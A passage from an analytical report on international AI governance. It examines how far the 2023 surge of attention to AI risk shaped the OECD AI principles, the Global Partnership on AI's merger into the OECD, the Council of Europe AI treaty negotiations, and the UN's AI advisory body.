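In a questionnaire that the OECD sent to government delegates in December 2023, most of those who answered chose disinformation and threats to cybersecurity when asked about the risks of advanced AI. This suggests that loss of control was not their main worry. Only seven of the 46 adherents responded, according to the note beneath the report's chart, although the report presents the result as the view of most adherents. The sample is too small to be strong evidence, but the result fits the rest of the text, where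 most of the new material concerns problems people could already see in chatbots and image generators. The capability shock therefore seems to account for more of the revision than the risk warnings do.

The surge also changed what the OECD's staff and experts worked on. In April 2023 the organisation formed an expert group on "AI futures" to study generative AI, and it later supported the G7's Hiroshima Process. But the principles kept their basic design, with five principles and five recommendations, all non-binding. Their political status did not rise either, since ministers adopted both the original and the 2024 revision. The surge changed the principles' content in a few places, but it probably had little effect on whether or when the OECD reviewed them.

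### From a climate-style panel to the Global Partnership

The Global Partnership began as a more ambitious proposal. In 2018, when Canada held the G7 presidency, Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau and French president Emmanuel Macron proposed an international panel on AI. It was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. According to Brookings, the proposal arose partly because Canada had some of the world's leading AI researchers, with a cluster in Montreal, and partly because Macron wanted France to have more influence in world affairs and in AI.

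At the G7 summit in Biarritz in 2019, every member except the United States supported the panel. Canada and France saw it partly as a check on the American preference for free markets in technology, and relations with Washington were already poor. The United States began supporting it in 2020, partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The panel was then renamed the Global Partnership on AI, because the Trump administration wanted no association with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Washington also supported placing the secretariat at the OECD and suggested basing the partnership on the OECD's AI principles.

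The partnership grew from 15 members to 29, and Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* lists Argentina, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia among them. Brookings considers this growth the partnership's clearest success. Other results were less impressive, which Brookings attributes to the partnership's design.

Centres in Montreal and Paris ran the expert working groups, so two governments oversaw nearly all the substantive work and the other members felt little ownership of it. This also made it hard to raise money, because governments can rarely fund another government's centre. To attract members, the founders had let them expect small or voluntary contributions. The uncertain budget led to frequent staff changes.

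The members and the experts also disagreed about the partnership's purpose. Many experts thought they had joined to recommend policy, as the original panel would have done. The United States and some large European countries insisted that governments should handle policy in forums such as the OECD, and that the partnership should produce practical tools. According to Brookings, the confusion frustrated the experts and left the partnership with few useful results.

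### Why it merged into the OECD

The immediate cause of the merger was an expiring agreement between Canada, France and the OECD, under which the OECD hosted the secretariat of the Global Partnership on AI. It was due to end in December 2023. The secretariat reported in June 2024 that members had spent 2023 negotiating a replacement without success (Global Partnership on AI, 2024). They extended the old agreement by six months to gain time.

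A working group that began with 18 members met five times between January and May 2024 and offered two options. The partnership could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or it could combine with the OECD's AI work under the partnership's name. Members chose to combine and announced the decision at a meeting in New Delhi in early July. All 44 countries that belonged to either body would take part as equals. The annual fee for countries that did not already pay into the OECD's core budget would fall from €54,000 to €20,000.

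The secretariat's reasons were lower costs, less duplication and simpler administration. Its note does not mention ChatGPT, generative AI or the new initiatives of 2023. The omission proves little, because a proposal about committees and fees might leave out the wider politics. But the timetable came from the hosting agreement, and the problems the merger addressed match those in Brookings' account. Brookings wrote after the merger and approved of it, which may have made the old partnership look worse. Still, the partnership's uncertain funding and unclear mission came from how it began, and both would have caused problems without the surge of attention to AI risk.

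Competition from other forums probably contributed too, though the most direct competitor was the OECD itself. Brookings describes how the OECD's expert network produced the practical tools the partnership was supposed to provide, and attracted experts who wanted their work to have an effect. One of those tools was the classification scheme of February 2022, so this competition began before ChatGPT.

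Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States all belonged to the Global Partnership on AI, but in 2023 they put much of their effort into two newer initiatives, the G7 process and the Bletchley summit. The summit commissioned an international report on the science of advanced AI, which was close to the work Canada and France had planned for their panel in 2018. The surge of attention to AI risk thus raised demand for this kind of work but did not rescue the partnership, which its founders had first imagined doing it.

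A merger or some other rescue was likely by the end of 2024 even without the surge of attention to AI risk. The new forums may have weakened the case for keeping the partnership separate, but no available evidence shows that they were decisive. Learning more would require minutes of the failed negotiations or testimony from the negotiators.

### Where both stand in late 2026

The principles are still gaining adherents. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, becoming one of ten adherents from outside the OECD, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025). The next report to the Council is due by May 2029 because the 2024 revision restarted the five-year reporting period. After that, the OECD has to report only once every ten years.

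The partnership survives as a name and a membership, with the OECD as its secretariat. Its members are 46 countries and the European Union, and the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* still lists the United States among them. Its ministers met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 and welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members. The co-chairs' summary of that meeting (Global Partnership on AI, 2026) lists work on AI policy tracking, computing capacity, farming, AI agents and the reporting framework for the G7's code. The OECD now publishes the partnership's research, such as *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), a set of interviews with organisations that use AI agents.

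The OECD has lost some of its earlier influence over the G20. In September 2026, all G20 members backed a separate, US-led set of principles. These favour existing regulators over new ones, and rules about demonstrated harms over rules about hypothetical risks, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026).

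## Under way before ChatGPT: the Council of Europe treaty

Unlike the OECD's principles, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI was unfinished when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It already had a mandate, a negotiating committee, a first draft and a deadline, so the surge of attention to AI risk did not create it. But the surge could still have affected when governments finished the treaty, what they agreed to and who took part. Five successive versions of the text are public, the earliest from June 2022, so readers can compare the text before and after ChatGPT's release.

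### From a feasibility study to a first draft

In September 2019 the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, set up a committee called CAHAI to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. CAHAI finished its work in December 2021. According to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*, CAHAI's last paper listed possible elements of a treaty and suggested sorting AI systems into low, high and unacceptable risk.

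The Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, also wanted a treaty. Its rapporteur, Ævarsdóttir, recalls in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2024) that in October 2020 the Assembly asked ministers for a binding instrument that non-European states could join. It wanted the treaty to cover companies as well as governments.

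A new body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), took over in January 2022 to negotiate the text and first met that April. Its chairman, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, proposed a "zero draft" of 28 articles on 30 June. Governments, companies and campaign groups sent in comments, and the committee discussed the draft in Strasbourg from 21 to 23 September, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022).

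At that September meeting, about ten weeks before ChatGPT's release, the European Union and the United States each affected the rest of the talks. In August, the European Commission had asked for authority to negotiate for the whole EU (Council of the EU, 2022). In Strasbourg, it unexpectedly announced that it needed more time to align the treaty with the EU's own planned AI law. Global Partners Digital (2022), a civil society group that took part as an observer, explained that this effectively stopped EU countries from negotiating individually. Those countries made up 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 member states.

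The United States proposed moving the drafting into a closed group of states that might join the treaty, and Canada and the United Kingdom spoke in favour. The International Chamber of Commerce, another observer, reported that the committee never formally approved the idea, but that the minutes presented it as approved (ICC 2023, on the following meeting, where the matter came up again). The closed group went ahead, so the public record of the bargaining is thin. Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) argued that the move broke the committee's own terms of reference.

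### Four months late

The treaty's original deadline was 15 November 2023, although the committee responsible for it was to exist until 31 December 2024. Both dates are in the committee's terms of reference, in the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021). The International Chamber of Commerce's report on the September meeting, *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, gives the November 2023 deadline, while other accounts describe the committee's full mandate, from 2022 to 2024.

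Ævarsdóttir reports that the committee submitted its text to the ministers on 15 March 2024, exactly four months late. By then the ministers had extended the deadline to 30 April 2024, in the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023). They adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The zero draft of June 2022 already had "202[4]" in the space for the date, which shows that the chairman had expected signature in 2024 from the start.

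The surge therefore did not bring the treaty forward from its planned date, but it might have prevented a longer delay. Negotiations often overrun, and the EU's pause had already delayed these, so the 2021 plan is not a reliable guide to what would have happened without ChatGPT.

The meeting schedule gives some support to the idea that the committee hurried. It had planned three full meetings in 2022 and four in 2023. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page lists two in 2022 and six in 2023. One of the two extra meetings only made up for the one missing from 2022, and the committee had chosen January for its next meeting before ChatGPT came out. The committee held no full meeting between 2 June and 24 October 2023, while the British government was preparing its summit and the G7 was preparing its code of conduct. Such a gap just before the deadline is odd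 if alarm about AI was pushing the negotiators to finish, although the closed drafting group may have met in between.

### Five versions of the text

The table compares the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022) with four later versions: the *Revised Zero Draft* (2023) of 6 January, the *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) of 7 July, the draft the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December, and the final text of March 2024. Square brackets in a treaty draft mark wording that governments have not yet agreed.

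| Subject | June 2022 | January 2023 | July 2023 | December 2023 | March 2024 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Covers "public or private actors" (Art. 4) | Still covers both (Art. 4), but gives public authorities their own chapter | Scope article mentions neither (Art. 4) | Three rival options (Art. 3) | Binds public bodies; each state chooses how to deal with companies (Art. 3) |
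| National security | Excludes only national defence (Art. 4) | Excludes only national defence (Art. 4) | Allows security exceptions that a state's law already permits (Chapter III) | Four rival options, plus an exclusion for defence (Art. 3) | Exempts national security and defence (Art. 3) |
| Bans and moratoria | Three bans (Art. 14); moratorium or ban as a last resort (Art. 13) | No list of bans; states must make a moratorium or ban possible (Art. 24) | States must set up mechanisms for a moratorium, ban or other measures (Art. 15) | Same wording, in brackets (Art. 16) | States must "assess the need" for a moratorium, ban or other measures (Art. 16) |
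| AI-generated content | No mention | Definition includes "text/sound/image generation" (Art. 2) | Definition covers systems that generate content (Art. 3) | OECD definition (Art. 2); bracketed duty on detecting AI-generated content (Art. 7) | OECD definition (Art. 2); duty on identifying AI-generated content (Art. 8) |
| General-purpose or frontier AI | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention |

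### The dispute over private companies

Ævarsdóttir calls the treaty's scope the most disputed provision of the negotiation. Under the zero draft, the treaty would have applied to AI systems regardless of who developed or used them. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* mistakenly described that draft as covering only the public sector, perhaps because another article set additional duties for public bodies.

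Before ChatGPT, some governments were uneasy about the treaty covering public and private actors equally. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft* (8 September 2022), Switzerland asked for the treaty to distinguish between the responsibilities of the two, and Japan called the scope unclear and too broad. Several other delegations asked for companies to be covered, but British officials, who wrote while their country was between governments, did not. Statewatch thought this matched the American position.

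The January 2023 draft moved some way towards the Swiss request. It kept companies within its scope but put the duties of public authorities in a separate chapter. It mostly required companies that provide goods and services in essential areas, such as health or housing, to comply with laws that already applied to them. Schneider, who prepared this draft, is Swiss, but that does not prove he was following his government's comments. His July draft avoided the dispute by covering any AI system that might interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, without mentioning who ran it. The committee had not yet discussed that article, which was Schneider's own proposal as chairman.

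By December the disagreement was in the text itself, as three options:

- Option A kept the July wording, with no distinction between public and private.
- Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them, and asked states only to take "appropriate steps" on private companies.
- Option C covered everyone in principle but let states deal with the risks from companies "progressively".

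The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, according to the National Law Review, while American negotiators wanted it to cover them only where a government opted in. The meeting of 23 to 26 January 2024 ended in stalemate. The law firm Akin reported in *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty with binding duties for companies.

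Under the compromise reached in March, each state must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to private actors working for them. For all other private actors, the state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and file a declaration explaining how. It can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". Ævarsdóttir, who attended several of the full meetings, complained that the closed drafting group settled this so late that the full committee had no time for a meaningful debate. The Assembly called the result a "significant loophole".

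State bargaining explains this outcome much better than the surge does. Public alarm should have made governments keener to cover companies, since ChatGPT came from a private company and the open letters of 2023 were mainly about private laboratories, but the text moved in the opposite direction. The Europeans wanted the signature of the United States, which had the leading AI companies and, as a non-member of the Council of Europe, could easily leave the talks. *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* (Lamont, 2024) similarly presents weaker duties as a concession to keep the United States, Canada and Japan involved.

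The surge could have weakened the treaty by giving opponents a new argument. SIIA's *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (January 2024), sent on behalf of American technology firms, argued that binding commitments could "derail the progress" President Joe Biden had already made on AI safeguards. Biden's main measures were voluntary commitments from companies in July 2023 and an executive order in October 2023, both partly responses to the surge. These measures may have strengthened the American position, but the American campaign to exclude companies from the treaty had begun before them. The news site Euractiv reported on it on 6 June 2023, in *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down*.

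### National security

The zero draft excluded national defence because the Council of Europe's founding statute puts defence outside its remit. It did not exclude national security, which also covers the work of intelligence agencies. In its September 2022 comments, Japan asked about the difference. By June 2023, according to Euractiv, governments were discussing a wider exemption, and the December draft contained four versions of such an exemption.

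The final text exempts activities that protect national security, on the understanding that they respect international law and democratic institutions. Ordinary police work remains covered unless national security is at stake. Governments commonly try to keep their intelligence agencies out of treaties, and this question was already being discussed before ChatGPT, so the surge of attention to AI risk does little to explain the exemption.

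### Bans and moratoria

The zero draft would have banned three kinds of AI use outright. Public authorities could not have used biometric data to identify people, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. Nobody could have used social scoring to decide who gets essential services, where this led to unfair treatment. The third ban covered any other use by public authorities incompatible with the values of a democratic society. The draft would also have required states to have the power to stop other systems if the risk was unacceptable and nothing else could reduce it.

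Several governments objected to the draft's bans in September 2022. Japan listed the articles on bans and moratoria among those it found "too ambitious". Malta complained that the draft prohibited the use of AI in certain activities when it should have dealt with the activities themselves, and Sweden asked why the chairman had chosen these practices. The list of bans was gone from the draft of 6 January 2023. These objections are a far more likely reason for the change than ChatGPT, which had been released five weeks earlier.

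The treaty's language on moratoria became weaker after the pause letter of March 2023 made "moratorium" a familiar word in the AI debate. The July and December 2023 drafts still required states to set up mechanisms for a moratorium, a ban or other measures. The final text requires them only to assess whether they need such measures, and each state judges for itself which uses of AI are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Assembly proposed restoring the stronger wording in April 2024, without success. The letter was about training powerful models and the treaty about particular uses of AI, but if the risk warnings had influenced the negotiators, one would expect the language on moratoria to have become stronger, or at least to have survived.

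### Generative AI

The changes in how the drafts treated AI-generated content are more consistent with the surge having had an effect. The zero draft's definition of an AI system covered "predictions, recommendations or decisions" but not content. In January 2023 the new definition listed generating text, sound and images as one of 13 functions. By July the definition was much shorter, and a system could count as AI only if it generated content or assisted or replaced human decisions.

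ChatGPT probably contributed to this, but the negotiators had other sources for the idea. The EU's proposed AI law had listed content among the outputs of AI systems since 2021, and image generators had reached the public in the summer of 2022. The definition in the December draft is almost word for word the one the OECD had adopted the month before. Microsoft's comments of September 2022 had suggested building on the OECD's definition, so a treaty negotiated without the surge might well have ended up with the same wording.

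The duty to help people recognise AI-generated content is better evidence. The feasibility committee had considered deepfakes and, according to a European Commission text on EU Monitor, a website that tracks EU policy, thought separate instruments for particular sectors should deal with them. The zero draft and the next two drafts contained no such duty. It first appeared in December 2023, in brackets, as a requirement for measures "to enable detection and transparency of content generated by artificial intelligence systems". The final treaty includes a milder version in its article on transparency.

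This reversed an earlier decision, and it came after a year in which anyone could produce convincing text and images. It is therefore the most plausible effect of the surge on the treaty's content. The December wording linked the duty to the article on democratic processes, which suggests that the negotiators were thinking about disinformation and responding to the capability shock. No version mentions extinction or humans losing control of AI, the subjects of the starkest risk warnings.

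*Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI* states that the Bletchley declaration and the G7's statements of 2023 influenced the negotiations, but identifies no article that changed as a result. The duty on AI-generated content is a good candidate, because the G7 asked companies for similar measures in its code of October 2023. If the code did influence that duty, part of the surge's effect on the treaty came through the G7.

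### Political will, participants and press attention

The surge of attention to AI risk might have mattered more to the politics of the treaty than to its wording. In May 2023, at a summit in Reykjavik, the Council of Europe's heads of state and government committed to finishing the treaty "as a priority". Until then, ministers and officials had handled it. The committee's renewed terms of reference required it to take account of the Reykjavik declaration, so the leaders' commitment reached the negotiators.

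The surge did not cause the summit. In early November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the Committee of Ministers decided to hold it, largely because of Russia's war against Ukraine. The leaders also had an ordinary reason to mention the treaty, which was due in autumn 2023 and was one of the organisation's most prominent projects. The surge may have given the treaty a more prominent place in the declaration. But the leaders' support did not overcome the disagreements, and the committee negotiating the treaty missed its deadline, six months after the summit.

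More states also joined the talks. Under the original terms, six non-member states could take part: Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States. By March 2024, Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay had joined too. The number of civil society, business and academic observers named in the terms of reference rose from 21 to 30.

The surge plausibly explains some of this growth, but other factors may have contributed. All the new states except Uruguay had endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, so they were interested in international AI rules well before ChatGPT. At least one of the new observer groups, the International Commission of Jurists, had sent comments on the zero draft by September 2022. Treaties also tend to attract participants once there is a draft to debate. Letters or minutes showing why each state applied would help settle the question.

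The effect of press attention is harder to assess. Euractiv was covering the talks by October 2022, and wider interest in AI gave the treaty's critics a larger audience. Campaigners appealed to that audience in March 2024 with an open letter that demanded equal coverage of companies and no blanket exemption for national security, and got neither. Public pressure evidently did not decide the main disputes, but it could have made failure more embarrassing. Governments that had promised to cooperate on AI in the declarations of autumn 2023 would not have wanted the first AI treaty to collapse. That might help explain why they resolved the January deadlock within seven weeks.

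The quick agreement has other possible explanations. The new deadline was close, the EU had settled the main points of its own law in December, and the compromise gave the United States most of what it wanted. The surge may have shortened the negotiations by some months, but governments had worked on the treaty since 2019 and would probably have finished some version of it by the end of 2025 anyway.

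### Signatures and ratifications

Ten parties signed the treaty on 5 September 2024: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Montenegro followed soon after. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, counted signatures from eleven member states, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

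The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. When Stoyanova wrote, no signatory had ratified it. The Council of Europe's treaty office keeps the current list of ratifications.

Even after ratification, the treaty's effect on companies will depend on the declarations that governments file. For this reason, Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, considered the treaty not especially binding, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*. Before its mandate ended in 2025, the negotiating committee completed a voluntary method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A permanent committee on new digital technologies has since replaced the negotiating committee.

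## Proposed in 2020, set up in 2023: the UN Advisory Body

The UN's advisory body on AI was first proposed more than two years before ChatGPT came out. The UN's web page inviting nominations in the summer of 2023, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the body as "initially proposed in 2020 as part of the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation". But the UN launched the body more than three years after the proposal, and the public record shows little work on it for most of that time. When ChatGPT came out, the UN body, unlike the Council of Europe's treaty, was still only a proposal, with no members and no starting date. The surge could therefore have affected whether the UN set up the body at all, as well as when and in what form.

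### From the High-level Panel to the Roadmap

In July 2018 Guterres convened a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, co-chaired by the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, a founder of the Chinese company Alibaba. Its 20 members served in a personal capacity. They reported in June 2019 on subjects from internet access to online security. Their recommendations on AI included that nobody should delegate life-and-death decisions to machines.

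The UN then collected comments and formed eight groups to discuss the recommendations. An annex to the UN's *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020) lists who took part. The leaders of the AI group were Finland, France, UNESCO, the UN's data initiative Global Pulse, the office of the senior UN official Fabrizio Hochschild, and the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter three years later. OpenAI, DeepMind and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk were also members.

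The UN thus heard from organisations worried about catastrophic risk from AI well before the surge, but this had little visible effect on the Roadmap, which Guterres published in June 2020. His examples of how AI could endanger people were lethal autonomous weapons and deepfakes. He based his case for an advisory body on three other problems. Developing countries were largely absent from the main forums on AI. More than 160 sets of AI principles existed, with no common platform to bring them together. And public authorities lacked the expertise to oversee the technology or use it well.

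To deal with these problems, Guterres wrote, "I intend to establish a multi-stakeholder advisory body on global artificial intelligence cooperation." This was a fairly soft promise. eTrade for all's *Digital Roadmap*, which ranks the commitments in Guterres's Roadmap by strength, puts "I intend to" below "I will", the phrase he used for a coalition on digital inclusion. He set a date of 2021 for a technology envoy but gave no date for the AI body.

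### A vacant post and a fading proposal

The envoy's office, which was to carry out the Roadmap, started badly. Guterres appointed Hochschild as envoy in January 2021 and put him on leave within days, while the UN investigated complaints of harassment and abuse of authority, according to Reuters' *UN chief puts technology envoy on leave over harassment inquiry* (2021). In October, PassBlue's *UN Signals That the Search for a New Tech Envoy May Be Underway* (2021) reported that Guterres apparently could not name a successor until the investigation ended. The Hill's *UN tech envoy out after investigation into workplace misconduct* reported that the affair also made it harder to raise money for the post, which depended on outside donors. Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, who already had another senior UN job, ran the office in the meantime.

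Over this period the AI body gradually disappears from the office's documents:

- In April 2021 consultations on the proposal "continue", partly through an online platform, in the United Nations' *Implementing the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2021).
- In October 2021 the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology's *Implementation of Outcomes of the World Summit on the Information Society* (2021) lists the office's work for the year, including a project on AI for road safety, but not the advisory body.
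- In December 2021 Spatolisano still called the body a "proposal", in the United Nations' *Remarks at International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2021* (2021).
- In July 2022 the body is missing from the United Nations' *Implementing the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2022).

The October 2021 omission may not mean much, because that report was about the follow-up to an older UN summit. The July 2022 omission is more significant, because that document was meant to record progress on the Roadmap and the previous edition had covered the AI body.

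The same update suggests that some of the Roadmap's other proposals were going ahead while others were fading. Guterres was about to appoint a leadership panel for the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting, so at least one of the new bodies he had suggested in 2020 was going ahead before ChatGPT was released. But the update did not mention a proposed global statement on digital trust, which the office had still been discussing with governments in 2021. It did not mention the AI body either, which by mid-2022 seemed to be fading.

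However, an undated page from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, describes the envoy's office as "coordinating the implementation" of the proposal. The page still describes the 2020 design, so it probably predates the changes of 2023. The office had apparently not dropped the idea, but the page lists no steps the office had taken.

The lack of a permanent envoy could explain much of this delay. Guterres appointed Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian who ran a research project on digital health and AI in Geneva, on 10 June 2022, according to WSA's *Amandeep Gill*. An envoy with that background might well have revived the AI body even without the surge of attention to AI risk. The July 2022 update came too soon after Gill's appointment to show what he planned. A planning paper for the body from the autumn of 2022 would seriously weaken the case that the surge led to its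 revival, but no such paper is public.

### How the body changed

The table compares the Roadmap's proposal with the body that Guterres launched on 26 October 2023. The details in the right-hand column come mainly from his launch speech, the UN press release *UN Secretary-General launches AI Advisory Body on risks, opportunities, and international governance* (2023), and the UN's *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.

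| | Proposal of June 2020 | Body of October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Guide the Secretary-General and others on AI cooperation, to improve inclusion, coordination and skills | Analyse AI and recommend how to govern it internationally |
| Members | Governments, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups | 39 individuals from 33 countries, serving in a personal capacity |
| Task | Share good practice, exchange views on standards, spread the work of UN agencies | Recommendations on governance, on risks and on uses of AI for development |
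| Deadline | None | First recommendations by the end of 2023, final ones by summer 2024; 12 months in all |
| Severe risk | No task concerning it | A shared scientific view of "risks and challenges", with no mention of extinction |

The officials who set up the body evidently worked from the 2020 proposal, because the opening sentences of the 2023 call for nominations match almost word for word the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*, a one-page summary of the Roadmap's plans. But the body resembled Guterres's 2018 panel more than the forum he had proposed. The forum would have brought institutions together indefinitely to exchange information, while the 2023 body was a temporary commission of experts who had to produce a report.

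Part of this change may have come quite late. Common Dreams' *UN Chief Demands Global Action on Disinformation, Hate, AI* quotes a June 2023 Al Jazeera report that the body would "regularly review AI governance arrangements", which sounds like a permanent task. The plan also grew. The United Nations' *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, a pre-launch page, gives a maximum of 32 experts and includes a request for outside contributors to support the body and its secretariat.

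Speed is the most likely reason for choosing individuals rather than governments. Governments would first have had to agree on which of them got seats, whereas Guterres could appoint experts himself. But the line between experts and officials was not strict. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) includes the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI and the head of an AI centre at a Moscow university.

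It is fairer to treat the 2023 body as the 2020 proposal redirected than as a new initiative, because the two had the same sponsor, the same office behind them and the same concern for countries outside the main AI forums. One could still argue that they differ so much that the body was a new initiative with an old name. The UN had reason to stress the connection, because a three-year-old proposal made the body look less like a hurried reaction.

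### From June to October 2023

AI was already part of the UN's wider digital negotiations by spring 2023. Guterres had proposed in 2021 that governments agree on a Global Digital Compact, a set of shared principles for digital technology, at a Summit of the Future. The *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Governance for the Global Digital Compact* (2023), published in April, gathered opinions on what the Compact should contain and what part the UN should play in governing AI.

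On 12 June, two weeks after the extinction statement, Guterres (2023) told reporters that the alarm over generative AI was "deafening", and loudest from its own developers (*Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*). He said these experts had declared AI an existential threat comparable to nuclear war, and added, "We must take those warnings seriously." He then warned that generative AI must not distract people from the harm that online hate and lies were already doing, which was the subject of the briefing.

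At the same press conference he announced the advisory body, saying it was "my intention to create" one (China Daily, 2023). The wording was much the same as in 2020, but this time he also gave a date, saying he planned to appoint the body in September (Lederer, 2023, *UN chief calls for coordinated global action on disinformation*). He added that he would favour a UN agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

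The UN Security Council held its first debate on AI on 18 July. According to *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres spoke there about AI's promise and its risks, and raised concerns about discrimination, surveillance, and peace and security. In August, Gill and Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, explained the plan in the university's *Secretary-General António Guterres Convenes Critical Body to Debate Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They wrote that generative AI had "made governments sit up and take notice", and that the world should have had a similar discussion about social media at the outset. They called the advisory body a first step towards the new UN entity that some experts and governments wanted.

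The UN had received more than 2,000 nominations by the 31 August deadline. Guterres launched the body in New York on 26 October, instead of in September as planned, and it met for the first time the next day.

Guterres's stated reasons had a different emphasis from those of June. In *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, he began with the year's "extraordinary advance in the capabilities and use of artificial intelligence", and mentioned a video app that had shown him giving a speech in flawless Chinese, a language he does not speak. He spoke at length about what AI could do for poorer countries and about how expertise was concentrated in a few companies and states. "Without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios," he then said, people with bad intentions could use AI to damage trust in institutions, divide societies and "threaten democracy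 itself".

The mention of chatbots is weak evidence that the surge caused the body, but the speech is better evidence of which part of the surge mattered. By October, Guterres was justifying the body mainly by what the new systems could do and who controlled them, and was deliberately distancing himself from the extinction warnings. The timing fits this. In June, two weeks after the extinction statement, he already had a month in mind for the appointments, so his staff had probably begun planning before the statement came out. The March pause letter could still have influenced them.

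### Why 2023?

The surge may have opened a policy window for a stalled proposal. If so, the proposal should have been idle before November 2022 and advanced soon afterwards, and officials should have reshaped it to suit the new situation. All three things happened. The body had disappeared from the main progress report in July 2022, Guterres gave it a date less than seven months after ChatGPT's release, and the final design was faster and more concerned with risk than the original. Gill's appointment could also explain the first two, but it explains the haste less well. A new envoy might revive an old project, but he would not normally ask experts who first met in late October to report by the end of December.

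The UN may instead have set up the body to give governments an expert report on AI before the Summit of the Future, where they were to adopt the Compact. If that had always been the plan, the body's timetable should follow the Summit's, and the Summit's early plans should include the body. The timetable fits well. Guterres said at the launch that the recommendations would feed into preparations for the Summit in September 2024, and the final report was due that summer.

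The July 2022 update describes in detail how the envoy's office was preparing the Compact. It lists internal working groups, regional consultations and a public website for suggestions, but no AI advisory body. Guterres had then proposed holding the Summit in 2023, so if the body was meant to advise it, it should have been close to starting work.

Even without the surge of attention to AI risk, the Summit gives a good reason to expect some kind of AI advisory group by 2024. The 2021 proposal for the Compact already suggested that it could "promote regulation of artificial intelligence". Somebody would have had to draft that part, and the UN often appoints experts for such work. Once the Summit moved to 2024, there was time to appoint some, and a suitable proposal already existed. However, the Summit does not explain why Guterres announced a group in June 2023.

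Fear of losing ground to other forums would also explain the date. If that was the reason, UN officials would have talked about their rivals, tried to act before them and given the body the job of connecting everyone's work. In June, Guterres mentioned the European Union's planned law and the summit Britain had announced five days earlier, and said the UN would "try to be in the center" of whatever networks emerged. The UN launched the body just before the G7's code of conduct and the Bletchley summit, and Guterres asked it to consider how to link existing initiatives.

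But some of this evidence would exist anyway. In 2020, when its main rivals were the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, the UN had already complained that initiatives were scattered and developing countries were absent, but this had not been enough to get the body started. The British announcement also came too late to have prompted the plan, though it may have made the UN keener to launch before November. Any increase in rivalry by 2023 came from new AI projects by the G7 and Britain. If the surge caused those projects, it also contributed to the UN's fear of losing ground.

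The three explanations are therefore compatible. The surge best explains the start, the Summit explains the end date, and rivalry may explain why Guterres launched the body in October and did not delay it further. Without the surge, given the Summit, the new envoy and the existing proposal, the chance of a comparable UN group on AI was perhaps 50% by September 2024 and closer to 15% by the end of 2023. With the surge, both chances might have been about 90%. Using these guesses in the formula for the probability of necessity, the surge gets about 44% of the credit for the body's existence by the Summit and about 83% for its existence by the end of 2023. The guesses could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points, but the surge's share of the credit would still be much higher for the 2023 date than for the Summit date, unless the envoy's office had been secretly preparing the body before ChatGPT.

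### From the advisory body to the scientific panel

The body delivered its interim report in December 2023, less than two months after its first meeting. According to a UN press release, the report set out functions that international governance should perform, including regular assessment of AI's progress, coordinated responses to emergencies and, eventually, binding rules on accountability. More than 50 consultation sessions followed, and the final report came out on 19 September 2024, days before the Summit, as IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* records.

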